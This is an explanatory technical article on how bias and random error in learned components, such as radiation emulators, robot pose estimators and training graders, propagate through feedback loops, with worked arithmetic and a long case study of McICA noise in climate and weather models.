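# Bias and random error in learned components inside feedback loops

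## Learned components, feedback loops and two kinds of error

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Most are neural networks, large formulas full of adjustable numbers that a training program tunes until the outputs closely match the examples. Scientists and engineers put such components inside larger systems to estimate a position, a heating rate or the quality of an answer. Often the larger system acts on the estimate, and the action changes what the component receives next. The component is then part of a feedback loop, in which some of its errors die out and others build up until the whole system ends up in a different state. The effect of an error depends on its size and on whether it averages to zero over many uses. Climate modellers were early to study whether errors average to zero, because some of their radiation calculations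 contained random error by design.

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to Åström and Murray's textbook on control engineering, defines feedback as two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. The loop is closed when the connections form a cycle and open when something breaks the cycle. Engineers use closed loops to correct errors. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot arm picks up an object of unknown mass. A movement computed in advance cannot allow for the extra weight, but a controller that keeps measuring the arm's motion can push harder when the arm lags. This correction depends on accurate measurements. FBSwiki lists as one drawback of feedback that it can carry sensor noise into the system, and a controller with a faulty reading will act to correct an error that does not exist.

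### Three loops

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns of boxes and advances the weather in small time steps. For processes that are too small or take too much computation to simulate directly, it uses simplified calculations called parameterizations. One of these, the radiation scheme, takes the temperature, humidity and clouds in a column and returns the rate at which sunlight and infrared radiation warm or cool each layer. This takes up much of the computing time, so several groups have built emulators, which are fast statistical approximations of a slower calculation. *Robustness of Neural Network Emulations of Radiative Transfer Parameterizations* (Belochitski and Krasnopolsky, 2021) describes a pair of small neural networks, one for sunlight and one for infrared, that replace the entire radiation scheme of a US forecasting model and run up to a hundred times faster. The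 networks are part of a feedback loop, because the heating rates they return change the air temperature, which changes the winds and clouds, and the altered column becomes their next input.

*AdaptManip* (Byrd, Baek and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk up to a box, lift it and carry it away. One neural network estimates the box's position and orientation from a camera and the robot's body sensors. It must keep doing this while the robot carries the box, when the robot's hands and body often block the camera's view. A second network, the controller, uses the estimate to set the walking speed and the targets for the waist and arm joints. The robot's movement changes where the camera points and can make the box shift or slip, which affects the next estimate. The robot has rubber hands without working fingers and holds the box by friction alone, so an estimate that places the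 box a few centimetres too far to the left could make it lose its grip.

A training run for a language model (a program that generates text) contains a slower loop. The model writes answers to a batch of problems, and a grader scores each one. The grader, which papers often call a verifier, may be a program that runs tests or another model that judges text. The training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, and the adjusted model writes the next batch. If the grader scores long answers slightly too high, the model will tend to write longer answers, and the grader will then have more long answers to score.

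The host system is everything in the loop except the component under study. It may be the rest of the climate model, the robot with its controller and its box, or the language model with the training algorithm and the problems. Experimenters can sometimes hold the host system fixed and swap the component. *MarUco* (2026) reports such a comparison on a flexible surgical robot. The same control law, with the same gain (the strength of its response to an error), ran once on position readings from a printed marker and once on a learned estimate that needs no marker. The experimenters also loosened the stopping thresholds for the learned estimate to allow for its errors, so the host system was not entirely fixed.

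### Bias and random error

A component's error is the difference between its output and a reference, which is a trusted calculation, measurement or judgement. For a radiation emulator, the reference is the original radiation scheme. For the box estimator, it is the box's true position, which is known exactly in a simulator but not in a real room. For a grader, it might be a careful expert's verdict.

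JCGM (2012), the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, treats the true value of a quantity as unknowable in practice. It therefore allows substitutes, such as a measurement standard with negligible uncertainty or an agreed value, like 9.80665 metres per second squared for the standard acceleration of free fall.

Bias is therefore always relative to a reference, which may itself be wrong. Even for radiation, where the physics is well understood, the references disagree a little. According to *Radiative flux and forcing parameterization error in aerosol-free clear skies* (2015), reference models validated by observations typically agree to within 1 watt per square metre. The parameterizations in climate models are roughly half as accurate for infrared radiation and worse for sunlight. An emulator could match one of those parameterizations without bias and still reproduce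 all its errors. Similarly, a grader that agrees perfectly with hurried human raters reproduces their mistakes.

JCGM defines systematic error as the part of the error that stays constant or varies predictably when the same thing is measured repeatedly. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, and JCGM notes that its average is generally assumed to be zero. These definitions need a small adjustment for learned components. Many neural networks always return the same output for the same input, so repeating the measurement would reveal no random error. Their errors vary because their inputs vary, so the useful average is over many uses in the host system. Bias is the part of the error that remains after averaging, and random error, or noise, is the part that varies from use to use and averages to zero.

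In symbols, let e be the error in a single use (output minus reference) and let b be the average of e over many uses. Then b is the bias and e − b is the random error. The usual summary of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of e². Writing e as b + (e − b) and squaring gives three terms: b², 2b(e − b) and (e − b)². The middle term averages to zero, because b is constant and e − b averages to zero. The average of (e − b)² is the variance, which leaves

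**mean squared error = bias² + variance**

Two hypothetical radiation emulators illustrate what we can't see from the sum. Their errors are in kelvin per day, and the errors from the four uses recur indefinitely in random order.

| Emulator | Errors in four uses | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.7, +0.1, +0.1, +0.7 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| B | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

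A and B have the same mean squared error. Over 100 uses, however, A's average error is still about 0.4 in size, while B's is typically only about 0.05.

Real accuracy scores also fail to separate bias from random error. In *climt-paraformer*, Wang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate a parameterization of moist convection, the rising of warm, damp air that produces showers and thunderstorms. They scored each network by its root mean squared error divided by the natural spread of the predicted quantity. One network scored 0.15 for heating. Either a constant offset of 15 percent of the spread or purely random error of the same size would give that score.

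The figure of 0.05 for emulator B also assumes that its errors are independent, meaning that knowing one error doesn't help predict the next one in time or the neighbouring one in space. The typical error of an average then shrinks with the square root of the number of uses, so over 100 uses it falls from 0.5 to 0.5/√100, or 0.05. If B's errors instead came in runs of 25 identical values, perhaps because a bank of cloud sat over the column for that long, 100 uses would contain only four independent errors, and the average would typically be off by 0.5/√4, or 0.25.

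The host system can create such runs by itself. Belochitski and Krasnopolsky used a forecasting model whose operational version computes radiation once per model hour and updates most other physical processes every 150 seconds. Each heating rate, including any error in it, therefore applies for 24 of those updates.

An average error of zero can also hide systematic errors. An emulator C might have an error of +0.5 under cloud and −0.5 under clear sky, with each condition holding half the time. Its overall bias would be zero and its mean squared error 0.25, so in the table it would look identical to B. Over a stretch of ocean that is nearly always cloudy, it would heat the air too much nearly all the time. This is conditional bias, an error that averages to zero overall but not within a particular kind of situation. When Belochitski and Krasnopolsky put their emulators into a newer forecasting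 model, the global average of radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere changed by less than 1 percent, while some regions changed by more and in opposite directions. These are differences between whole simulations, so they mix the emulators' errors with the response of the clouds, but the global average still hides the regional changes. Conditional bias is a particular worry in a loop because the loop can keep the system in the kind of situation where the error has a constant sign.

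### Offline and online tests

Researchers can look for these errors offline or online. An offline test runs the component on stored inputs and compares each output with the reference, so the outputs have no effect on later inputs. An online test, or closed-loop test, runs the component inside its host system, where its outputs do affect its later inputs. Wang and colleagues first scored their networks on stored columns of air, then used them in place of the original convection scheme in simulations of up to ten years.

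Offline tests are easy to run and repeat, and they can measure bias and variance directly, but they cannot show how the host system responds to an error. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) illustrates how much offline and online results can differ. It tested a network for cloud microphysics (the formation of droplets, ice and rain) inside the ICON climate model. Raising the number of training samples from 200,000 to 20 million improved the offline score only modestly, from 0.67 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Online, the model became numerically unstable after 5 days with the smaller training set but ran for at least 10 years with the larger one. The paper concludes that offline skill alone is a poor measure of online stability.

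A simulation can run for ten years without crashing and still have the wrong climate. Belochitski and Krasnopolsky set a stricter standard for an emulator, which is that results with it should be physically identical to results with the original parameterization. This cannot mean the same weather on the same day, because the atmosphere is chaotic, and even two runs with the original scheme soon diverge if their starting points differ slightly. Differences between runs of the same system that arise from chance alone are called its internal variability.

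A workable standard has to allow for some errors. A component's errors are harmless when the statistics of the whole system are indistinguishable from those obtained with the reference. For a climate model, the statistics might be average temperatures and the distribution of rainfall. For the robot, they might be how often it delivers the box and how often it drops it. For a training run, the measure might be how good the finished model is when judged by the reference instead of the grader. The most common failure would be drift, in which the whole system slowly moves away from the reference's behaviour.

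A weakness of the standard is that a finding of "no difference" depends on the number of runs and on which statistics the experimenters compared. With three runs of each kind, internal variability can hide a real effect that thirty runs would reveal.

### The rule from radiation modelling

On radiation modelling, Belochitski and Krasnopolsky write, "Unbiased, random, uncorrelated errors in radiative heating rates do not statistically affect forecast skill." They base this on work that Pincus and colleagues published in 2003, and they add a physical reason. When a small random error warms one patch of air slightly too much, the air there becomes slightly unstable, and the surrounding flow mixes the disturbance away. The land surface has no such mixing, so errors in the radiation that reaches it can have larger consequences.

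Under the rule as worded, errors do not reduce forecast skill if they are unbiased, random and uncorrelated. Belochitski and Krasnopolsky also suggest treating these properties as necessary conditions for a successful emulator. That is a separate claim, and a stronger one in practice, because it implies that an emulator with any bias at all will fail. It could be false even if the original rule is true, since a bias might be too small to matter over the length of a forecast. Experiments with unbiased noise would not show whether it is true.

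The rule also applies to forecasts, which last days, whereas a small bias in a climate simulation can act for decades. The physical argument behind the rule is specific to moving air. For the same conclusion to hold for a box estimator or a grader, something else in the host system would need to have the same effect as mixing in the atmosphere.

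## How an offset and random noise pass through a simple loop

Mixing in the atmosphere protects a forecast because it shrinks old errors while new ones arrive. Other systems shrink errors by other means, and some do not shrink them at all. A single number captures much of the difference. Let x(t) be the system's deviation after t steps, meaning the gap between its actual state and the state it would have reached with the reference in place of the component. Let e(t) be the component's new error at step t. The simplest model of a loop is then

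**x(t+1) = a·x(t) + e(t)**

where a is the fraction of an existing deviation that survives one step. If a is 0.9, the system loses a tenth of its deviation at every step. If a is 1, it keeps all of it, and if a is above 1, the deviation grows even without new errors. The error e(t) has two parts: an offset b, which is a bias with the same value at every step, and noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s (the square root of the variance, and roughly the typical size of the noise).

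### Loops that keep every error

With a = 1 and no deviation at the start, x(1) = e(0) and x(2) = e(0) + e(1). After T steps, x is the sum of the T errors, so engineers call this system an accumulator. The offset adds b at every step, for a total of bT. The noise partly cancels itself. If the errors are independent, their variances add up to Ts², so the standard deviation of the total is s√T.

Here is the result for an offset of 0.1 and noise ten times as large (s = 1):

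| Steps | Deviation from the offset | Typical deviation from the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The accumulated offset, bT, equals the typical accumulated noise, s√T, after (s/b)² steps, or 100 in this case. This number also determines how many samples it takes to detect the offset. The average of 100 independent errors has an uncertainty of s/√100, or 0.1, so an offline test on 100 samples can't reliably tell this offset from zero. If the component will run for a million steps, the offline test needs far more than 100 samples.

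The same arithmetic applies to gyroscopes, which measure how fast a vehicle is turning. Software adds up the readings to find the vehicle's orientation. *An introduction to inertial navigation* (Woodman, 2007) derives both growth laws and reports that noise in a small Honeywell gyroscope typically causes an orientation error of 0.2 degrees after one hour and 0.28 degrees after two. A constant bias of 1 degree per hour would cause as much error as the noise after 2.4 minutes and five times as much after an hour.

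In a complete navigation unit, however, Woodman found that noise contributed most to the drift in position, which averaged more than 150 metres after 60 seconds. A bias has little time to build up in a minute. Engineers can also remove most of a constant bias beforehand by averaging the output of a stationary gyroscope and subtracting the result, but they can't correct the noise this way.

An uncorrected offset accumulated in an index that the Vancouver Stock Exchange started at 1,000 in 1982. Saarland University's *The Software Horror Picture Show* records that the index had fallen to about 520 after 22 months, when the correct value was 1,098.892. According to WordDisk's *Vancouver Stock Exchange*, the software recalculated the index about 3,000 times a day from its previous value and dropped every digit after the third decimal place. Each recalculation removed between 0 and 0.001 points,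 or 0.0005 on average. At 3,000 recalculations a day, that comes to 1.5 points a day and about 30 in a month of trading, close to the reported monthly loss of around 25.

Rounding to the nearest thousandth would have produced errors with the same variance but no bias. These errors would typically have added up to about a third of a point over the roughly 1.4 million updates in those 22 months.

### Loops that forget

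When a is below 1, each error fades after it enters. Writing out the loop equation for several steps gives

**x(T) = e(T−1) + a·e(T−2) + a²·e(T−3) + …**

For the offset, every e equals b, so the total approaches b(1 + a + a² + …) = b/(1−a). For the noise, multiplying an error by a multiplies its variance by a², so the total variance approaches s²(1 + a² + a⁴ + …) = s²/(1−a²), and the standard deviation approaches s/√(1−a²).

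| a | Multiplier for an offset, 1/(1−a) | Multiplier for independent noise, 1/√(1−a²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 |

The effects of the offset and the noise no longer grow without limit, but a loop with a long memory still amplifies the offset much more than the noise. At a = 0.9, an offset of 0.1 leads to a permanent deviation of 1, a tenfold increase, while noise with s = 1 makes the system fluctuate around that value with a standard deviation of about 2.3.

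Designers can sometimes turn an accumulator into a loop in which old errors fade. Woodman added magnetometers, which sense the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, to the navigation unit. The software used that direction as an outside reference to correct its estimate of the unit's orientation, and the average position error after 60 seconds fell from over 150 metres to about 5 metres.

Alagharu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems*, report an offset that levels off. They trained a neural network to simulate how something such as an infection spreads through a network, one step at a time, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. On a power-grid network, it overcounted the affected nodes by 1.6 percent after one step, 2.4 percent after two, 3.2 percent after five and 3.3 percent after ten. A loop with b =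 1.6 and a = 0.5 would give 1.6, 2.4, 3.1 and 3.2. Four measurements are too few to establish the mechanism, and the overcount might also have leveled off because the spread was running out of new nodes to reach.

Alagharu and colleagues used the learned simulator to compare candidate strategies, and they argue that the overcount did little harm because it raised every candidate's score equally. They also tried a version without the known spreading rule built into its final stage. Its one-step error was almost the same as the original's (0.0061 against 0.0059), but its bias after ten steps was 8.7 percent instead of 1.7 percent.

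### Loops that enlarge errors

If a is above 1, the formulas become b(aᵀ−1)/(a−1) for the offset and s√((a²ᵀ−1)/(a²−1)) for the noise. Both grow exponentially. With a = 1.1, b = 0.1 and s = 1, the offset produces a deviation of about 116 after 50 steps, and the noise produces a typical deviation of about 256. After that, their ratio hardly changes. The noise builds up even though it averages zero, because the loop magnifies the first few errors so much that later ones are too small to cancel them.

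*Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) derives a worst-case limit on the accumulated error of any learned step that runs repeatedly on its own output. The limit is the sum of the sizes of all past errors, each multiplied by the true system's largest amplification once for every step since the error occurred. Because the sum ignores sign, the limit is the same for an offset as for noise of equal size.

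Researchers can measure a directly to find out whether a real network enlarges errors. In a system with many variables, a is replaced by the size of the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in each input variable alters each output variable. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, measured this for 29 neural emulators of a standard chaotic test equation. Two of them predicted the next state directly, and their largest eigenvalues were about 1.05 and 1.06 per step. Their errors grew until the forecasts were useless, within a few hundred steps. The other 27 predicted a rate of change and left a conventional numerical method to take the step. Their largest eigenvalues were very close to 1, so they act as accumulators while the errors stay small.

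### Noise that changes slowly

The multiplier of 2.3 applies when successive errors are independent. Suppose instead that neighbouring errors have a positive correlation r, errors two steps apart have correlation r², and so on. A new error then tends to have the same sign as the existing deviation, because it is correlated with the earlier errors that caused that deviation.

Squaring both sides of the loop equation and averaging shows the size of the effect. Let V be the variance of x. Then V = a²V + s² + 2aK, where K is the average product of the deviation and the new error. The deviation contains the error from k steps ago with weight aᵏ⁻¹, and that error has a correlation of rᵏ with the new one. Adding up these contributions gives K = s²r/(1−ar), and solving for V gives

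**standard deviation of x = s/√(1−a²) × √((1+ar)/(1−ar))**

With a = 0.9 and r = 0.9, the second factor is about 3.1, which raises the multiplier from 2.3 to about 7.1. The multiplier is 9.6 at r = 0.99 and exactly 10 at r = 1, the same as for an offset. The loop amplifies errors that tend to alternate in sign less than independent ones, and r = −0.5 lowers the multiplier to 1.4.

In an accumulator, a correlation of 0.9 multiplies the long-run effect of the noise by about 4.4. The accumulated effect of the 0.1 offset then takes roughly 1,900 steps to match that of the noise, instead of 100.

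Slow noise of this kind is common in sensors. Inside GNSS's *Inertial Error Propagation* describes a constant bias as too simple a model even for cheap motion sensors. It adds noise and a slowly varying bias whose correlation with its own past fades exponentially, as in the formula above. The slowly varying part is strictly random error, because it averages to zero over a long enough period. But if that period is longer than the flight, the error acts as a bias on the navigator, and a measurement before take-off may not have removed it.

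### Errors that repeat with the input

A trained network's errors usually vary only because its inputs do, and the inputs may barely change once the loop has settled. Consider a network whose errors average to zero over the test set and have a standard deviation of 1. If the loop settles near one input, the network repeats the error for that input, perhaps +0.8, at every step. With a = 0.9, the deviation approaches 8, whereas the multiplier for noise would give a typical deviation of 2.3.

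A network's errors count as random only if its inputs vary quickly compared with the loop's memory, which lasts about 1/(1−a) steps. A humanoid robot standing still with a box in its hands gives its position estimator nearly the same image many times a second, so taking more readings does little to average out the error.

Ainslie and colleagues saw this in their 27 near-accumulators. Most took very small time steps, so the state, and with it the network's error, barely changed from one step to the next. For six emulators, they fitted the growth of the error over the first 100 steps to a power of the number of steps. Independent noise would give a power of 0.5 and a constant offset a power of 1. The measured powers ranged from 0.92 to 1.00.

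An error that depends on the input also changes the loop itself. Near a resting point, the network's error is approximately f + g·x, where f is the error at that point and g is how much the error changes per unit of x. The loop then becomes x(t+1) = (a+g)·x(t) + f. With a = 0.9, a slope g of 0.05 doubles the offset's multiplier from 10 to 20, and a slope of 0.11 makes the loop unstable. Ordinary accuracy scores measure the error's size but not its slope. Ainslie and colleagues point out that training reduces the one-step error, but researchers rarely examine the sensitivity that determines how errors propagate.

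### A push on the system and an error in the reading

So far, each error has acted as a push, which moves the system itself. An error in the heating rate from a radiation emulator works this way. The robot's box estimator is different, because it acts as a sensor, and its error reaches the box only through the controller's response. To separate the two cases, let d be a constant push, let c be a constant error in the reading, and let u be the controller's action. The target is x = 0, and the controller sees y = x + c:

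**x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + d**

A proportional controller applies a correction proportional to the latest reading, u = −k·y. Once the system settles, x(t+1) = x(t), so x = (d − kc)/(1 − a + k). The controller reduces the effect of the push but does not remove it, because it acts only while the reading is off target. *Feedback Systems*, a control textbook by Åström and Murray (2020), shows a similar shortfall when the target changes. In its example, raising the gain from 1 to 5 cut the remaining error from 50 percent to 17 percent, but a gain of 8 made the system unstable.

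The usual remedy is integral action, in which the controller also sums past errors and responds to the total. The sum and the controller's action keep changing as long as the reading is off target, so the system can come to rest only when the reading is exactly on target. Åström and Murray prove this assuming only that the system comes to rest, so the result also holds for nonlinear systems.

The proof concerns the reading, however, and y = 0 means x = −c. The table shows the settled deviation for a = 0.9 and k = 0.4:

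| Controller | Constant push, d = 0.1 | Reading too high by c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 |
| Proportional | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Proportional with integral action | 0 | −0.5 |

Integral action completely removes the effect of a constant disturbance but passes on the sensor's offset in full. A thermostat with integral action can hold a room at 20 degrees despite an open window if the heater is strong enough. But if its thermometer reads one degree too high, it will hold the room at 19.

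The general formulas show that this is a property of feedback, not just of the example. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) uses P for the system's response and C for the controller's. A push changes the true state by P/(1+PC) times its size, and an error in the reading changes it by −PC/(1+PC) times its size. For constant signals in the example, P is 10 and C is 0.4, which gives the factors 2 and −0.8 used in the table's middle row. A stronger controller reduces the effect of a push but increases the effect of a reading error. Integral action makes C infinite for constant signals, so the first factor becomes 0 and the second becomes −1.

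Random errors in the reading are easier to handle than an offset. *Frequency Domain Design*, a chapter from the first edition of Åström and Murray's textbook, notes that sensor noise usually varies rapidly and makes the controller's output jump about, which wears out motors and valves. Smoothing the readings with a filter can suppress much of this noise, although too much smoothing makes the loop less stable. An offset passes through the filter unchanged, and removing it requires a second source of information, such as occasional checks against a better sensor. A learned robot controller that receives position estimates with a constant offset has the same problem.

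People with diabetes are part of a loop like this when they set their insulin doses by a glucose meter. Campos-Náñez, Fortwaengler and Breton (2017), in *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy*, simulated 30 days of treatment with models of 43 commercial meters. They used the same random events in each run, so the differences came from the meters alone. A meter's bias moved HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over the preceding months, in the opposite direction, as the formula predicts. A meter that reads too high leads people to take more insulin, which lowers their true glucose.

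### When noise is harmless

Noise leaves a system's long-run behaviour essentially unchanged when four conditions all hold. The rule from radiation modelling covers the two about the errors. The other two are about the host system and what people want from it.

The noise must average to zero in every situation the loop spends time in, not only overall. The hypothetical emulator C has an error of +0.5 under cloud and −0.5 under clear sky. In a loop with a = 0.9, it would push the deviation towards +5 in a long cloudy spell and towards −5 in a long clear one.

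Errors must also stay correlated for only a short time compared with the loop's memory. If a network makes the same error whenever it gets the same input, how long its errors stay correlated depends on how fast the host system changes the input. The same network can therefore meet this condition in one loop but not in another.

The loop must be stable, with *a* comfortably below 1, and nearly linear over the range in which the noise moves it. Errors of +1 and −1 have equal and opposite effects in a linear loop but may not in a strongly nonlinear one, where noise with an average of zero can then shift the system's average state.

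Finally, the outcome that matters must be an average over many steps. In the stable loop with a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and s = 1, the noise causes a typical deviation of 2.3 at any single step, more than twice the offset's contribution of 1. But the noise contributes about s/((1−a)√N) to the average deviation over N steps. After 10,000 steps this is 0.1, while the offset still contributes 1.

Some outcomes depend instead on the error at a single moment. A robot can drop its box because of one bad estimate, and a patient can have a dangerous drop in blood sugar after one misleading reading. *The Financial Impact of Inaccurate Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems*, which builds on the simulations of the 43 meters, found that both bias and random error affected clinical outcomes.

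## Random and systematic errors compared in climate models

The Monte Carlo Independent Column Approximation (McICA), a method for calculating radiation through patchy clouds, introduces random error by design. The errors average to zero but affect almost every calculation, so modellers needed to know whether using McICA would change a climate model's climate.

### Radiation through patchy clouds

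A radiation scheme calculates fluxes, the amounts of radiant energy that cross a square metre each second, at every level of a column of air. In global models of the 2000s, these columns were typically 100 to 500 kilometres wide, according to *Tests of Monte Carlo Independent Column Approximation in the ECHAM5 Atmospheric GCM* by Räisänen, Järvenoja and colleagues. Clouds vary over much shorter distances, but most models keep only summary figures for them, such as the cloudy fraction of each layer and the average amount of water.

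Average cloud thickness is not enough to determine how much sunlight an area reflects, because a cloud twice as thick does not reflect twice as much. A water cloud of optical thickness τ (a measure of how strongly it blocks light) reflects roughly a fraction τ/(τ+13) of the sunlight that reaches it. A uniform cloud with τ = 13 reflects half. If the same water covers only half the area, with τ = 26 and clear sky elsewhere, the cloudy half reflects two-thirds and the whole area reflects one-third.

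Models do track how much of the sky is clear, so their errors are smaller than this. In the 2011 workshop paper *Radiation*, Pincus estimates that ignoring cloud variability causes a bias of several percent over areas a few hundred kilometres across. Nearly every global model reduced the clouds' optical thickness by an arbitrary factor to compensate.

The vertical arrangement of clouds also matters. Two half-cloudy layers shade half the ground if their clouds line up and all of it if they don't overlap. A column with n partly cloudy layers has 2ⁿ possible combinations of clear and cloudy layers, or 1,024 for ten layers.

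The benchmark method, the Independent Column Approximation, divides a column into many narrow subcolumns. At each level, a subcolumn is either clear or completely overcast. The method calculates the radiation through each subcolumn separately, ignoring light that travels sideways between them, and averages the results.

This takes a great deal of computing, because the calculation across the spectrum must be repeated for every subcolumn. Gases absorb some wavelengths much more strongly than others, so a scheme has to do a separate calculation for each of 100 or more spectral intervals and add up the results. The scheme of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses 252 intervals (Hogan and Bozzo, 2018, *A Flexible and Efficient Radiation Scheme for the ECMWF Model*).

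### One cloud state for each spectral interval

Let Fᵢ(s) be the flux that spectral interval i contributes when the cloud state is s, meaning the arrangement of cloud in one subcolumn. The benchmark flux is

**F = average over all s of Σᵢ Fᵢ(s)**

With 100 subcolumns and 252 intervals, it takes 25,200 calculations for each column every time the model updates its radiation. McICA instead draws one cloud state at random for each interval and calls it sᵢ:

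**F ≈ Σᵢ Fᵢ(sᵢ)**

This takes 252 calculations, as many as a single uniform cloud would need, and the average is still right. Each draw is equally likely to pick any of the subcolumns, so over many draws Fᵢ(sᵢ) averages to the mean of Fᵢ(s) over all of them, and adding these means over the intervals gives F. This holds however the clouds are arranged.

The noise in a single estimate depends on how many independent draws go into it. Suppose half the subcolumns are clear and let 800 watts per square metre (W/m²) reach the ground, while the other half are cloudy and let through 300. The true average is 550. If 100 intervals contribute equally and each draws its own random subcolumn, each adds either 8 or 3 W/m², with a standard deviation of 2.5. The standard deviation of the sum is then 2.5 × √100, or 25 W/m². Using one random subcolumn for every interval would give either 800 or 300, an error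 of 250 each time, although the average over many estimates would still be 550. Real intervals contribute unequally, which makes the noise larger than in this example.

McICA produces no noise under a clear sky or a perfectly uniform cloud, because every draw gives the same answer. Papers on McICA therefore call its errors "conditional random noise". The size of the noise depends on the clouds, but its average is zero for every kind of cloud, so it is not a conditional bias. *Evaluation and optimization of sampling errors* describes a simple way to reduce the noise by drawing only from the cloudy subcolumns. The scheme can calculate the clear part once and weight it by its area. In the example above, where all the cloudy subcolumns are alike, this would remove all the noise.

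### The 2003 test

Belochitski and Krasnopolsky base their rule about harmless errors on *A fast, flexible, approximate technique for computing radiative transfer* (Pincus, Barker and Morcrette, 2003), which introduced McICA. Pincus and colleagues tested McICA in the ECMWF's global model, where, according to Räisänen and colleagues, the noise had a negligible effect.

Averaging helps to explain this. Pincus puts the noise in one model's surface fluxes at around 10 W/m² for a single calculation. If a model with this much noise calculated radiation every three hours and the errors were independent, a 90-day season would include 720 errors at each location, and their average would typically be 10/√720, or about 0.4 W/m². Averaging over the season would not reduce a systematic error of 1 W/m².

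### Why the air forgets and the ground does not

The flow mixes small, local heating errors away, and Pincus and Stevens, in *Adapting LES radiation to models at large scales*, put this argument into a formula for a layer of low cloud. They compare the energy that noise adds to motions of size ℓ with the energy those motions already have. For a given strength of noise, the ratio is proportional to

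**(δx/ℓ) × (ℓ/h)^(1/9)**

where δx is the width of a grid box and h is the depth of the layer. The first factor dominates, so the influence of the noise falls almost in proportion to the size of the motion. For motions ten times larger, the ratio drops to about 13 percent of its former value. The noise is strongest at the smallest scales, where it spreads out and disappears quickly, while most of the flow's energy is in larger motions.

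The ground has no such mixing, so a patch of soil that gets too much sunlight stays too warm until it loses the extra heat. In terms of the simple loop, a (the fraction of a deviation that survives one step) is close to 0 for a small patch of air and much closer to 1 for the ground.

Pincus and Stevens (2012), in *Approximation, random error, and the coupling of radiation calculations to dynamical models*, found that a version of the ECHAM climate model was insensitive to even very large random errors in the heating of individual grid boxes of air, but that large errors in the surface fluxes changed how the simulation developed.

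Forecasters have indirectly tested the same explanation. Weather centres often perturb their models on purpose so that the spread of an ensemble (a set of runs of the same model, usually from slightly different starting points) shows how uncertain the forecast is. According to Pincus, noise that is independent from one grid box and time step to the next does not widen an ensemble, so these perturbations have to be correlated in space and time to have an effect. He mentions one counterexample, a 2008 experiment with random convection.

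### Six models over two weeks

Noise that had little effect on the ECMWF model might affect a climate model with more sensitive clouds or a different land surface. Räisänen and colleagues report that, in other early tests, the noise also had a negligible effect in a model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. But a model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research showed a slight but distinct response when the noise was strong.

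In a seminar abstract, *Assessing the Monte Carlo Independent Column Approximation (McICA) in Large-scale Atmospheric Models*, Barker and Cole (2005) announced a comparison of several models using short runs. They hypothesized that if the noise had no visible effect on the large-scale flow after 15 days, it was unlikely to matter over longer periods. Short runs also take little compute, so each group could run ensembles at several noise levels.

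Three years later, *The Monte Carlo Independent Column Approximation* (Barker, Cole and colleagues, 2008) reported the results from ensembles of 14-day simulations with six global models. No version of McICA that a modelling centre might use had a statistically significant effect in any model, even on precipitation, which might be sensitive to random heating because it comes in short bursts. Two models did respond to an "academic" version with deliberately excessive noise, most strongly in low cloud and surface temperature.

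Using six models makes the result more general, but the short runs could miss slow effects. The hypothesis is reasonable for effects that start in the clouds, which react within hours or days, but weaker for snow cover, deep soil and the ocean. If part of the system has a response time of about a year, a constant forcing produces only about 4 percent of its eventual effect in 14 days, so a shift too small to detect in two weeks could become visible after several years. In six-year runs of ECHAM5, Räisänen and colleagues found a very small but statistically detectable effect from a reasonable version of McICA. *Tests of Monte Carlo Independent Column Approximation With a Mixed-Layer Ocean Model*, by Räisänen, Järvenoja and Järvinen, examined the case of an ocean whose temperature can respond.

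### Weather forecasts

The ECMWF adopted McICA for its operational forecasts in June 2007, and Hogan and Bozzo write that many weather and climate models have since adopted McICA, the shortwave scheme introduced alongside it, or both. But a weather forecast has much less time to average out noise than a climate simulation, and people use it to find out things like tomorrow's temperature in one town rather than the average over a season or an ocean.

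Hill, Manners and Petch (2011), in *Reducing noise associated with the Monte Carlo Independent Column Approximation*, compared the two kinds of error in the UK Met Office's global forecasting model. The systematic error came from the usual simplified treatment of clouds, which assumes that each cloudy layer is uniform and that layers overlap according to a fixed rule. A simple version of the Monte Carlo approximation (McICA), which removes this bias but adds noise, made forecasts of near-surface temperature worse. After the researchers reduced the noise, McICA produced better forecasts than the simplified treatment.

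The ranking therefore depended on the amount of noise, as the arithmetic of the simple loop would suggest. With noise of 10 W/m² again and a hypothetical bias of 1 W/m², the average of the noise falls to the size of the bias after (10/1)² = 100 independent radiation calculations. Hogan and Bozzo describe a high-resolution ECMWF forecast that calculates radiation every hour and an ensemble forecast that does so every three hours. At those rates, 100 calculations take about 4 days in the first and 12.5 days in the second. Until then, the averaged noise at any one place is larger than the bias.

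Hill and colleagues show that unbiased noise can reduce the skill of weather forecasts of near-surface temperature, at least when the noise also reaches the surface fluxes. This limits the rule that Belochitski and Krasnopolsky take from the 2003 paper.

The ECMWF's later experience is consistent with theirs. *ECRAD* (2016) describes a new version of the centre's radiation scheme in which McICA produces less noise in the heating rates. The reduction improved temperature forecasts by a small but significant amount. The new scheme became operational in July 2017.

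### Sampling the spectrum over time

The success of McICA suggested a more drastic use of noise. Most models save computing time by updating radiation only every N time steps. Pincus and Stevens object that the resulting errors are largest where the weather is changing fastest, so they are not random. There is also no theory for choosing a safe value of N.

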